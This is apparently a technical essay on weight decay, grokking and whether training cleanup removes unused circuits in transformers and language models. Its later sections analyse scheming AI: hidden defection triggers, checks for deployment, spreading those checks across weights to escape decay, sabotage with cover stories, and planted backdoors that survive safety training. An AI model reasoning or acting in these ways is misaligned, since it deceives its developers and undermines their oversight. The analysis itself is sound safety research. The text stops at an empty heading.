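In ungrokking, experimenters cause the loss of generalization by removing data. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that loses the more flexible of two abilities while training on the same kind of data throughout. It loses in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without any change to the weights.

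Singh and colleagues showed a 12-layer transformer eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also had the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels in its weights. To tell these strategies apart, they replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random for each sequence. Only a network that reads the labels from its input can score above chance on this test.

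Singh and colleagues describe a case that is, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. In-context learning appeared early and then slowly disappeared while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability had peaked. Training sequences practically never repeated, so the network faced new combinations at every step. But no training sequence had changed labels, so losing the ability to handle changed labels did not raise the training loss.

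They obtained these results without regularization. When they added an L2 penalty, in-context learning declined more slowly, and with a strong enough penalty it persisted for as long as they trained. The network's small success at recalling labels from its weights faded instead. They infer that the in-context circuit needs a smaller norm than the circuit that recalls labels, and Varma and colleagues suggest the same explanation, but nobody measured the two circuits' norms separately. Above a penalty of 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, apparently because the penalty restricted the whole network too much.

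In-context learning still faded when weight decay acted only on the attention layers, but it lasted better when decay acted on the layers of neurons between them or on the part that processes the images. Other research suggests that transformers store facts largely in their neuron layers, so decay there would penalize memorized labels more.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined the replacement of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer that contained only attention heads. The network had memorized which label belonged to each character, but it could use that memory only if the label also appeared in the input, so it had not switched to pure memory. Its accuracy was 98.7% when the input contained the right label next to the wrong image, and below 0.1% when the label was missing.

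The network moved from the old strategy to the new one by changing its first layer and reusing its second, rather than by removing a whole circuit and building another. The second layer copied a label from the input to the output under both strategies and hardly changed during the switch. The heads in the first layer had linked each label to the image before it, but they later attended mainly to the label itself.

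This network's earlier training also affected what it learned later. The team trained some copies only on sequences that required remembered labels, then switched them to the usual data. Copies switched early temporarily developed in-context learning, but those switched late never did, although the usual data allowed it.

The training loss probably determined which strategy lasted. In the usual data, the matching images were different drawings of the same character, which made matching imprecise. When the team used identical drawings, in-context learning persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one. They did not test weight decay in the small network, so the evidence that decay protects in-context learning comes from the 2023 experiments.

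### A cheap rule that is wrong elsewhere

In modular addition, the Fourier circuit is both correct and efficient, so the task cannot show whether weight decay favors correct rules or efficient ones. A variation on sparse parity can distinguish the two. Suppose the right answer is the product of three inputs, each +1 or −1, and a fourth input equals that product in every training example but is random elsewhere. A network can then get every training example right by copying the fourth input, but on unseen inputs copying is right only half the time.

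The eight-neuron solution for the product has a squared parameter norm of 16. Copying takes only two neurons:

ReLU(x₄) − ReLU(−x₄)

This has a squared norm of 4. The two circuits give identical outputs on the training examples, so Varma and colleagues' theorem applies, and the training loss is the same for both. Suppose a network starts with the correct circuit and gradually shifts a share of the output to the copying circuit.

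| Share from copying | Squared norm | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 11.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 8.8 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 100% | 50% |

Every shift toward copying lowers the norm, so once the copying circuit has begun to form, weight decay pushes the network all the way to copying. Test accuracy stays perfect until copying supplies half of the output, then drops at once to 50%. The process resembles grokking in reverse, because cleanup removes the correct circuit. If the network learned to copy first, nothing would push it to learn the product, just as the generalizing table in the simulation by Varma and colleagues never grew when it was less efficient. The "misgrokking" experiment of Lyu and colleagues is a real case of this kind.

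An experimenter could protect the correct circuit by adding training examples in which the fourth input differs from the product. A few might not be enough, because the network could keep copying the fourth input and memorize the exceptions. The correct rule has the smaller norm only when storing the exceptions adds more than 12 to the squared norm. The outcome would depend on how many exceptions the training set contains, much as grokking depends on the number of examples.

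## What weight decay does to unused circuits in large language models

Cleanup in the running example took 4,600 epochs with very strong weight decay. Language models train for many more steps, but with lower learning rates and weaker decay. We can calculate from these three quantities whether decay has time to remove anything from the models.

### The half-life of an unused weight

If a weight receives no gradient, each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. After n steps, the fraction left is

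(1 − ηλ)ⁿ ≈ exp(−ηλn)

This falls to one half after

ln 2 / (ηλ)

steps, where ln 2 is about 0.693. In the running example this half-life is about 690 steps, so the 4,600 epochs of cleanup would shrink an unused weight to 1% of its original size. The delay before small networks grok scales with 1/(ηλ) too.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in trillions of tokens of text. They then train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward it for successful answers of its own (reinforcement learning). A learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, plausible values for pretraining, give a half-life of about 23,000 steps. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of about 0.000001, which raises the half-life to 6.9 million steps with the same decay.

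Recent models have similar settings. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open language models. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, trained for 450,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.00014 and a weight decay of 0.073. Training therefore lasted 6.6 half-lives, long enough to shrink an unused weight to 1% of its original size, the same fraction as in the running example's cleanup.

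DeepSeek pretrained the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) for about 447,000 steps, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.00026 to a tenth of that. It trained most weight matrices with the Muon optimizer rather than AdamW, but the calculation still applies. Decay under Muon also subtracts ηλ times each weight at every step, as *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes.

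Later training stages are much shorter and use lower learning rates. In *AMBER* (2026), which trained web-browsing agents with 9 and 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning lasted 100 steps. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) trained smaller Llama 3.2 models with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Training run | Learning rate | Decay | Half-life in steps | Length in steps | Unused weight left |
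|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, cleanup | 0.001 | 1 | 690 | 4,600 | 1% |
| K2-Horizon 375B, pretraining | 0.00014 | 0.073 | 68,000 | 450,000 | 1% |
| K2-Horizon 7B, pretraining | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 39,000 | 1,100,000 | under 0.000001% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, pretraining | 0.00026, later lower | 0.1 | 27,000 at first | 447,000 | 0.01% |
| Llama 3.2, supervised fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 0.01 | 2.3 million | 3,000 | 99.9% |
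| AMBER agents, reinforcement learning | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 6.9 million | 100 | 99.999% |
| Llama 3.2, reinforcement learning | 0.000001, later lower | 0.01 | 69 million or more | 1,000 | over 99.999% |

Pretraining therefore lasts long enough for decay to remove a weight that receives no gradient, but the later stages do not. In the last row, decay may have no effect, because each step should multiply the weights by 1 − 0.00000001, and a computer that stores this factor as a 32-bit number rounds it to exactly 1.

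Even in pretraining, a weight would have to go unused for a long time before weight decay shrank it much. In the largest K2-Horizon model, halving an unused weight would take 2.3 trillion tokens. The next stage, mid-training, lasts 57,000 steps at a falling learning rate, and an unused weight would keep about 81% of its size through it.

The K2 Team chose the decay with this time scale in mind. The team measures how quickly decay discounts old weight values as a fraction of the whole run, 1/(ηλT), where T is the number of steps. For four of the six models, it made this fraction roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of training tokens per parameter. A model with four times as many tokens per parameter therefore goes through about twice as many half-lives.

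### From single weights to circuits

A circuit usually passes through several layers. If its output is a product of L weights and none of them receives a gradient, each step multiplies the output by (1 − ηλ) L times over, so the output has a half-life of only

ln 2 / (Lηλ)

For a path through four weight matrices in the largest K2-Horizon model, the half-life is 17,000 steps. By the end of pretraining, the path's output would shrink to about a hundred-millionth of its original size. Even with this speed-up, decay is too slow to matter in reinforcement learning. At AMBER's settings, even a product of 60 weights would have a half-life of 115,000 steps.

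An unused circuit fades more slowly when it shares weights with a circuit that training still needs. If three of the four weights are shared, the gradient maintains them and only the fourth fades, with the ordinary half-life of 68,000 steps. If all four are shared, the unused circuit may not fade at all. Memorization and the general rule shared neurons in the networks of He and colleagues, and a language model must fit far more tasks into its weights.

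#### How little support a weight needs

Most weights in a language model receive some gradient on every batch, so the half-life describes an extreme case. A weight holds steady when the processed gradient u equals −λw. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam’s Secret Sauce*, write Adam's update in a form that makes u easy to calculate:

u = (running average of g) / (√(running average of g²) + ε)

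Here g is the gradient and ε is a tiny constant. If the gradient always has the same sign and size, u is close to 1 or −1, no matter how small the gradient is (as long as it is well above ε). A u of size 0.0015 is enough to hold a weight of 0.02 against a decay of 0.073, so a very small but consistent gradient can maintain the weight.

Infrequent gradients can also be enough to maintain a weight. The K2 Team's running averages keep 90% of their previous value at each step for g and 95% for g². With these settings, a single isolated gradient moves a weight by about 5.8 learning rates in total over the following steps. Decay moves a weight of 0.02 by 0.0015 learning rates per step, so one supportive batch in every 4,000 steps, or 134 billion tokens, would maintain it. Real weights need more frequent support, because gradients from unrelated text between those batches would increase the average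 of g² and make each supportive update smaller.

Weight decay therefore affects rarely used circuits quite differently from circuits that are never used. An ability that helps with a few documents in every hundred billion tokens might survive all of pretraining, while a weight that receives no gradient would shrink to 1% of its original size.

#### Noise from random batches

Unlike the network in the running example, a language model sees a different batch at every step. Even if a weight has no useful effect on average, individual batches push it up or down at random. Suppose each push has the full size η and a random sign, as in sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that uses only the gradient's sign. Random pushes and decay then balance when the weight's typical size is

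√(η / (2λ))

This is about 0.03 for the largest K2-Horizon model, more than the weight of 0.02 in the example above, so an unused weight would end up as random noise rather than zero. The noise would reach 0.02 after about 20,000 steps, well before decay had halved the original weight, so it can blur an old circuit sooner than decay shrinks it.

This estimate is rough. Orvieto and Gower trained more than 1,300 language models and found that a sign-based method with momentum closed 96% of the performance gap between plain gradient descent and Adam, so sign descent is a fair but inexact approximation. Real gradients are also correlated across weights. A circuit that adds up thousands of weights can average out much of their noise, so it may still work when its individual weights look random.

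### Training on text that rarely repeats

In the running example, every training pair came back at every epoch, and the gradient could keep renewing the memorized answers. A language model sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. Writing out the AdamW update over many steps shows what happens to an old example. After T steps, the weight is

w(T) = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ w(0) − η × [u(T) + (1 − ηλ)u(T − 1) + (1 − ηλ)²u(T − 2) + …]

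Wang and Aitchison described AdamW's weights as a moving average of past updates. An update counts in full when the optimizer makes it, half as much after one half-life, and a quarter as much after two.

The memory of a passage that never returns can therefore fade without competition from a generalizing circuit. In grokking, by contrast, the network must still answer the same training examples, and it switches to a circuit that does so with smaller weights. Bordt and colleagues found in 2025 that weight decay increased the forgetting of individual benchmark questions that language models had seen during pretraining.

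Developers can also exempt some weights from decay. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a memory module called Engram, which is meant to separate memorization from computation. Engram has 196 billion parameters, most of them in tables indexed by short sequences of tokens. DeepSeek applies no decay to these tables, to the token embedding or to the matrix that produces the logits. The optimizer also skips any table row whose gradient is close to zero. If a sequence stopped appearing in the training text, its entry would soon stop changing instead of shrinking with further training.

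#### Decay as a change in the learning rate

Training on the data only about once also weakens the usual reason for using weight decay, which is to prevent overfitting. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on web text. Even without decay, the gap between its loss on training text and on new text was close to zero, so there was hardly any overfitting to prevent. Decays of 0.1 and 0.3 still lowered the final training loss.

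They traced the benefit to the effective learning rate, which for Adam is approximately

η / (parameter norm)

Adam's steps have roughly the same length regardless of the size of the weights. A step of fixed length turns a small weight vector through a larger angle than a large one, so if decay halves the norm, each step changes the proportions of the weights about twice as much. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without decay but raised its learning rate to match the effective learning rate of the runs with decay. The model reproduced the whole loss curve of those runs.

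The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. Most developers train in bfloat16, a faster format that stores numbers less precisely, and the runs without decay diverged partway through in that format. In a separate bfloat16 test with longer inputs and a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without decay diverged, while runs with decay stayed stable. So decay can stabilize language model training in bfloat16, a practical use that has little to do with removing circuits.

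Weight decay improved test accuracy in image networks that passed over their data many times, but D'Angelo and colleagues found that the parameter norm could not explain the improvement. Some runs ended with the same training loss and parameter norm but different test errors. They conjecture that decay keeps the training loss from falling too far, which preserves the noise from random batches, and that this noise steers the network toward solutions that generalize. They conclude in their abstract that decay "is never useful as an explicit regularizer", but write "seldom" in their closing section.

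"Seldom" fits the evidence better. The running example had no batch noise, yet it grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularization, so decay must have helped differently there. The experiment with the matched learning rate also does not show what happens to unused circuits, because two models can have identical loss curves and still differ in circuits that do not affect the loss.

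#### Normalization layers

Normalization layers, which nearly all large language models contain, complicate comparisons of circuit efficiency. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a list of values by their root mean square:

output = x / √(average of x²)

Doubling every value in the input to a normalization layer leaves the layer's output unchanged. So if weight decay shrinks all the weights that feed the layer by the same factor, the network still computes the same function, and only the effective learning rate changes.

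However, normalization does not protect a circuit that weakens while others do not. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer normalizes and uses as input. Normalizing rescales the whole total, so a circuit that contributed only a small share of it before still contributes a small share afterward.

An unused circuit can also weaken a useful one's signal through normalization. Suppose the useful circuit's contribution has a root mean square of 3 and the unused circuit's has one of 4, in an orthogonal direction. The total is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so normalization reduces the useful part to 3/5, or 0.6. Without the unused circuit, it would be 1. If a stronger useful signal would lower the training loss, training creates pressure to shrink the unused circuit even without weight decay. But later layers can often compensate by amplifying what they read, which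 would remove most of this pressure.

### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

Stronger weight decay in pretraining appears to make a model easier to change afterward. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including reasoning, language understanding and safety. They call a model's ability to learn during fine-tuning its plasticity.

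With 20 training tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 1, ten times the usual 0.1, gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. With 140 tokens per parameter, the best value tested was 0.3. The model that predicted text best after pretraining was often not the one that did best after fine-tuning. In the longer runs, decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 gave validation losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, but the models trained with 0.3 and 1 did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the one trained with 0.1.

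Han and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They found that stronger decay made properties such as a text's topic easier to read from the model's internal values with a simple linear classifier. It also narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and on new text, which suggests that the models retained fewer details of particular passages. D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no such gap in their smaller model, so this effect may be too slight to appear in every set-up.

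The third effect concerns the attention layers and comes closest to removing circuits. Attention compares tokens using the product of two weight matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues had argued that decay on the two matrices favors a product with few independent directions. If a direction has strength s, one matrix contributes a factor a and the other a factor b, with ab = s. The penalty on the direction is ½(a² + b²), and its smallest possible value is s. Because this penalty is proportional to strength, as with κ = 2 in the efficiency calculation, decay can eliminate a weak direction completely.

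In the experiments, weight decay reduced the number of significant directions mainly when it was strong. A decay of 1 roughly halved the number in the product that compares tokens, but had little effect on the matrices that carry information between tokens. At the usual value of 0.1, both kinds of matrix kept nearly all their directions. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary pretraining prunes a language model down to the few directions it needs. It is weaker evidence about particular circuits, because a direction can lose one use and keep another, and random noise can fill directions that decay has emptied.

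### From memorization to rules in language models

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalization in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten checkpoints from its pretraining, which used most of the data only about once. They counted a training passage as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, programming, commonsense questions and specialized knowledge.

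Different groups of passages reached a low loss at different times, and performance on related test questions rose later. This delay was longer for passages that took longer to memorize. Performance on mathematics and programming improved only after the model had memorized many more passages than commonsense questions required. Li, Fan and Zhou call this staggered generalization local grokking.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer sends a token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. This let the team follow changes in computation after the loss had leveled off. They recorded the sequence of experts each passage used and counted the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. The number of edits fell over time, so passages came to share more of their routes through the network. The experts a passage used in neighboring layers also became more alike.

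This resembles the shift from separate memorized answers to a common rule, but it is only loosely comparable to modular addition. A low loss on a passage that the model has seen about once may come from general knowledge of language, so "memorized" has a broader meaning here. The team also grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently got them right, so the grouping itself partly produces the sharp rise within each group. They did not identify a memorizing circuit or vary the weight decay, so the work does not show that decay removed anything.

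Memorized material can also become the basis for generalization. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) first made language models memorize data, then fine-tuned them on its meaning, and the models could then generalize over it. Removing the memorized data from such a model would remove something its general ability depends on. Rules therefore do not always replace memorization as they do in the running example.

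### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment offers a comparison closer to AI safety. A language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. A model trained on bad medical advice could have fitted the same data by giving bad advice only about medicine, so something other than the training examples must favor the general solution.

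Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared a general solution, which produces broad misalignment, with a narrow one, which confines misalignment to one task. They measured norm and stability, and reported that the general solution was more efficient and more stable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their argument: broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. This parallels circuit efficiency, except that the general solution here generalizes a harmful behavior.

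Weight decay probably doesn't cause this preference. At typical fine-tuning settings, it removes less than 0.1% of an unused weight. An efficient fine-tuned solution needs only a small change from the pretrained model, but weight decay pulls weights toward zero, not toward their pretrained values. Some methods train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Decay then does shrink the change, but still very slowly. A more likely explanation is that gradient descent runs for a limited time and favors whatever change lowers the loss fastest. Networks trained at a fixed norm also grokked, so networks can reach an efficient solution without weight decay.

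*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one kind of harmful data. None produced a model that fitted the data at least as well while behaving better on other topics. This agrees with the idea that the general solution is the easier of the two solutions to find, although a single combination of model and data is a narrow test.

Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that there is one general solution. They fine-tuned models on several harmful datasets and measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The models gave more harmful answers to closer questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

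They also compared the directions in a model's internal values that accompany misalignment. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned. A seemingly single general solution may therefore be several moderately broad ones, each shaped by its data, and a comparison of norms on one dataset may not apply to another.

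### Whether unused abilities disappear

A model that no longer shows an ability may have lost the circuit for it, or may still have the circuit but not use it. The half-lives make the second more likely after fine-tuning. In AMBER's run of 100 steps, decay would remove 0.0000002 from a weight of 0.02, while the gradient could move the same weight by up to about 0.0001, or 500 times as much. If such training erases an ability, the gradient must do it by overwriting weights the ability depends on.

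Several studies have found that fine-tuning masks abilities more than it erases them. Jain and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning typically leaves the underlying circuits in place and adds a small "wrapper" that changes how the model uses them. A little more training could then restore an ability that had seemed lost. The speed of this recovery is important evidence that the ability was still there, because a model that had lost it should need about as much training as one that never had it.

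Experiments on reversing misalignment show how easily this evidence can be misread. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) fine-tuned models to be misaligned and then trained them on well-behaved answers. A few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment, but much of that effect came from a difference in answer length. With lengths matched, the models still went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. These cycles show that the behavior was reversible, but not whether the earlier circuits survived each cycle or the models relearned them.

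Hidden behaviors that researchers planted in language models have also survived later safety training. Once a behavior no longer appears on the training inputs, the loss produces little gradient on the weights behind it, so any shrinking must come mostly from weight decay. At AMBER's settings, weight decay would take about 46 million steps to shrink those weights to 1% of their size.

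## Whether cleanup would remove unused strategic reasoning

A scheming model has to reason about more than its tasks. It must work out that good behavior now will serve its goals later, and it must recognize when to stop behaving well. A model whose only aim is to do its tasks needs neither kind of reasoning. The argument that weight decay would remove this surplus, as it removed memorized sums in the running example, rests on five premises:

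1. A schemer carries machinery that its training tasks do not need.
2. That machinery has weights of its own.
3. A cheaper circuit exists that does equally well in training, and training can reach it.
4. Weight decay is strong enough and lasts long enough.
5. The removal is complete.

Modular addition fits the third and fourth premises well, because the Fourier circuit can replace memorization with a smaller weight norm and the weight decay was very strong. It fits the second and fifth less well, because memorization can share neurons with the general rule and some of it can remain after cleanup.

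### The "use it or lose it" argument

The argument appears in a comment under Jermyn's *Training Trace Priors*, a post about models with hidden behaviors. Jermyn reasoned that the machinery for turning against the developers has to stay inactive during training, because if it activated, the model would get a high loss and training would move on to a better model. Parts that almost never activate in training are therefore a natural place for a hidden behavior, and Jermyn proposed penalizing them.

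Jermyn's simplest version applies to a circuit of logic gates that each output 0 or 1. If a gate outputs 1 on a share p of the training inputs, its entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A gate's entropy is 1 bit if it outputs 1 half the time, 0.08 bits if it outputs 1 on 1% of runs, and 0 if it never outputs 1. The follow-up post *training trace priors and speed priors* describes the penalty's target as the decision to defect, which at its simplest is a gate that outputs False throughout training and True in deployment.

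A penalty on low entropy would also discourage useful specialized circuits. For example, it would penalize an image classifier for having a separate circuit for dogs if dogs were rare in the training data. Jermyn therefore preferred a milder rule that only requires each gate to produce each output some minimum number of times.

A commenter suggested that ordinary weight decay might achieve the same thing more simply. If some weights do not contribute to the loss, the gradient will not stop decay from shrinking them toward zero. The commenter called this "use it or lose it" but said it probably would not work and would be a partial solution at best.

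Jermyn replied that a model can escape this pressure if every weight is involved some of the time. Suppose the model uses a different part of the network for each input to check whether it is in deployment. The check never comes out true in training, yet no part of the network goes unused for long. The commenter objected that the weights that choose the location would also be subject to decay, and that nothing in training would push a model to spread its checks across the network.

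Jermyn answered with an example that involves no attempt to hide. Suppose the network's layers come to act as an interpreter, with each block of layers carrying out one line of an internal program. A loop in the program runs longer for some inputs than for others, so the line that checks for deployment runs on different layers depending on the input. The check uses the interpreter's weights, which ordinary tasks keep in use.

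Weight decay can still act on the interpreter's program, because the network has to store it somewhere. If the weights contain an instruction to defect that never runs during training, nothing counteracts the decay of the weights specific to that instruction. Jermyn's example is stronger if the model composes the instruction from general knowledge each time, because then there is no stored instruction for decay to remove.

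### What each part of scheming does in training

A circuit can be "unused" on training inputs in three senses. A redundant circuit helps, but another circuit could do its work alone. An idle circuit runs without changing the output, and a dormant circuit never becomes active. The memorizing circuit in modular addition was useful at first and became redundant once the Fourier circuit could replace it.

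The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning a schemer may need. It has to decide to do well in training for the sake of its later goals, and check whether the time has come to escape or take over. It may also undermine its developers early, for example by inserting backdoors into code, in which case it has to reason about both the sabotage and a cover story. The table also includes the defection itself.

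| Part of scheming | On training inputs | Type of circuit | Main pressure on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to do well | Runs and shapes the answers | Redundant if another motive could replace it, otherwise needed | The gradient maintains it until a rival takes over |
| Checking for an opportunity | Runs and concludes "not yet" | Idle | Decay, unless other tasks share its weights |
| Early undermining | Runs and changes the answers | None of the three | The gradient removes it if graders notice |
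| Carrying out the defection | Does not run | Dormant, if it has its own circuit | Decay |

#### The decision to do well

The most important part of scheming is the reasoning that motivates the model to perform well, and this is also the part least like an unused circuit. If a model does its tasks because it has concluded that good performance protects its goals, its reward depends on that conclusion. Weakening the reasoning would worsen performance, and the gradient would then restore the reasoning. The reasoning becomes redundant only once the model has another motive that produces the same behavior, such as caring about the task itself.

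#### The check for an opportunity

Carlsmith expects the check to be harder than the decision, at least for models only somewhat more capable than people. Developers may set traps that look like opportunities, and the model has to avoid them all. Carlsmith compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to provoke one. The model may miss its chance if it checks too little, but too much checking leaves less capacity for its tasks and may reduce its reward.

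Such a check is idle as long as its result never affects an answer, but it can still receive a gradient. If a threshold blocks its signal, small changes to the weights have no effect and the gradient is zero. But if the signal reaches the output through a weight close to zero, the gradient on that weight is the signal times the error at the output. When the signal and the error are correlated, training strengthens the connection, so the idle circuit can become useful for another purpose before decay removes it.

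#### The defection

For a dormant circuit, the effect of decay is easy to calculate. Take a single ReLU neuron with incoming weights u, a threshold θ and an outgoing weight v:

output = v × ReLU(u·x − θ)

On every training input, u·x is below θ, so none of the three quantities receives a gradient. If decay has shrunk them all to a fraction c of their original size, the same inputs still trigger the neuron, but its output is c² times what it was. If the developer applies decay to the weights but not to the threshold, the neuron fails sooner. With θ = 2 and u·x = 3 before decay, it stops responding once c falls below 2/3, which takes a little over half a half-life.

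However, a model may not need a dormant circuit to defect. Another commenter on Jermyn's post described a model trained on a few sums of single digits, always with the smaller number first. When it later answers 10 + 2 correctly, the input is new, but the model may be applying the same algorithm as before. Similarly, a model that always picks the plan that best serves its goal could use the same planner to cooperate under supervision and defect without it. Training would then exercise every weight involved in the defection.

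### How much of a schemer has its own weights

Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited transcript of a talk, divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective. Hubinger admits that real models may not divide so neatly. An honest model and a schemer both need the first two parts to do well on hard tasks, so they differ mainly in the objective.

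On this view, a schemer performs more computation than an honest model but doesn't need more circuits in its weights. Hubinger gives the example of a model that works out during each task what its developers want. The model holds that understanding in its activations, the temporary values it computes for one input, while weight decay acts only on weights. As long as ordinary tasks require planning and knowledge of how AI training works, decay cannot remove a schemer's ability to reason about its training, though it could at most remove a small trigger or a goal.

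Weight decay might also change the model's goal without removing the scheming. Hubinger points out that once a model complies with training for the sake of a long-term goal, its training performance no longer depends on which goal that is. The reward then produces no gradient toward one long-term goal over another, so only regularization affects which one the model has. Weight decay would favor whichever goal takes the smallest weights to represent.

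Weight decay poses a similar risk to an honest model. If a cruder goal produced the same behavior in training with smaller weights, decay would push the model toward that goal, as in the sparse-parity example, where copying one input displaces the correct rule.

### Whether an honest circuit is cheaper

Carlsmith's rough estimate is that a schemer's extra reasoning uses about 0.1% of the computation that could go toward earning reward. This assumes that the model performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input and uses at least ten of them to decide to do well in training. A schemer may need fewer parameters to represent its goal, because almost any long-term goal will do, while an honest model has to represent the right one. But Carlsmith estimates that pointing to a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. By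 these estimates, the share of computation that a schemer uses for the extra reasoning is larger than the share of parameters that it saves by having a simpler goal.

Carlsmith calls the estimate hazy and names several ways it could fail. A model might do its strategic reasoning in parallel with its other work, or remember the decision instead of repeating it for every input. Both savings are also too small to stand out from the noise of training and the effects of choices such as when to stop. Neither saving matters if training has enough "slack", Carlsmith's word for how far it tolerates a model that is slightly worse than it could be.

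The step count also has no direct connection to weight decay. Ten extra steps reduce the reward only if the model needs them for something else. If the hardest training task takes 9,000 of the 10,000 available steps, the decision doesn't reduce the reward. The decision affects the parameter norm only through the weights specific to it, and Carlsmith notes that the extra reasoning may need additional machinery in the weights.

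Slack matters less for dormant circuits. Training can choose between two working circuits only if it is sensitive to the difference between them, but weight decay shrinks any weight that no gradient maintains by the same fraction per step, whether the circuit has ten weights or ten million.

#### Keeping the conclusion and dropping the reasons

In a footnote, Carlsmith suggests that a model might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Once the stored conclusion produces the good behavior, gradient descent might fix it in place and remove the goals that led to it. This process resembles cleanup more closely than the removal of an unused part does.

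Storing the conclusion probably takes less capacity than deriving it, because the long derivation leads to a single conclusion that applies to every task. In the two-hop experiments of Wang, Yue and colleagues, by contrast, each fact supported many conclusions, so a chain of lookups replaced the stored conclusions. If cleanup removed the derivation and left the conclusion, the model would pursue good training performance for its own sake. It would no longer be scheming, but it would not necessarily be honest, since it might still do whatever earned reward.

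#### Grokking as evidence of a single solution

Hubinger used grokking to argue that training may have low path dependence, meaning that it converges on one simple solution whatever happens along the way. Under high path dependence, similar training runs can produce models that generalize differently. A grokking network spends a long time in an apparently unhelpful state but still arrives at the exact algorithm, which suggested to Hubinger that the outcome was "overdetermined". Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but took both possibilities seriously.

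When a listener asked about weight decay, Hubinger agreed that it was mostly responsible for pushing the network to grok, and took this as evidence of a built-in preference for simplicity. Hubinger also suggested that without decay, the gradient might be too small to do anything during the plateau. Rounding errors in the softmax can make the gradient this small.

Grokking only partly supports low path dependence. Networks that start from different random weights usually give the same answers on every input, but they use different key frequencies. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi et al., 2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily. Both learned the same features, but sometimes encoded them with very different efficiency. The outcome of the ungrokking experiments also depended on whether a network started with the Fourier circuit.

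*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* lists phase changes like grokking among the possible reasons for low path dependence. One reason it gives for high path dependence is that features are hard to build from sequential parts that are useless separately. Nanda and Lieberum gave much the same explanation for why the Fourier circuit forms so late. Grokking therefore involves an obstacle that could make the training path matter. Networks usually overcome it in modular addition, but they can remain stuck when the task is less favorable or there is less data.

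Even if training converged on the simplest solution, the result would not necessarily be an honest model. Hubinger compares three kinds of model that all behave perfectly in training. One has its developers' full objective built in, another has a pointer to whatever the developers want, and the third is a schemer with some long-term goal of its own. As the developers' objective becomes more complicated, the first two need longer descriptions, while the schemer's goal can stay as simple as before. Hubinger's argument therefore implies that training would produce schemers more reliably if it always found the simplest solution.

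Hubinger and Carlsmith disagree about how much complexity the right goal adds to a model. Hubinger expects this amount to rise with the complexity of what developers want. Carlsmith thinks that a capable model already represents the relevant concepts, so pointing to one of them adds almost nothing. Both mainly discuss description length, which can vary separately from the parameter norm. Applying either view to weight decay would require measuring how large the weights for each goal need to be.

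They agree that a preference for speed would disfavor schemers, but Hubinger doubts that developers could exploit this. In translation models of different sizes, the smallest model that fitted the training data had about the worst test loss. Hubinger concludes that a strong preference for less computation produces models that generalize badly, so developers would avoid it. This evidence is indirect because it uses parameter count as a proxy for computation.

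### Timing and incomplete removal

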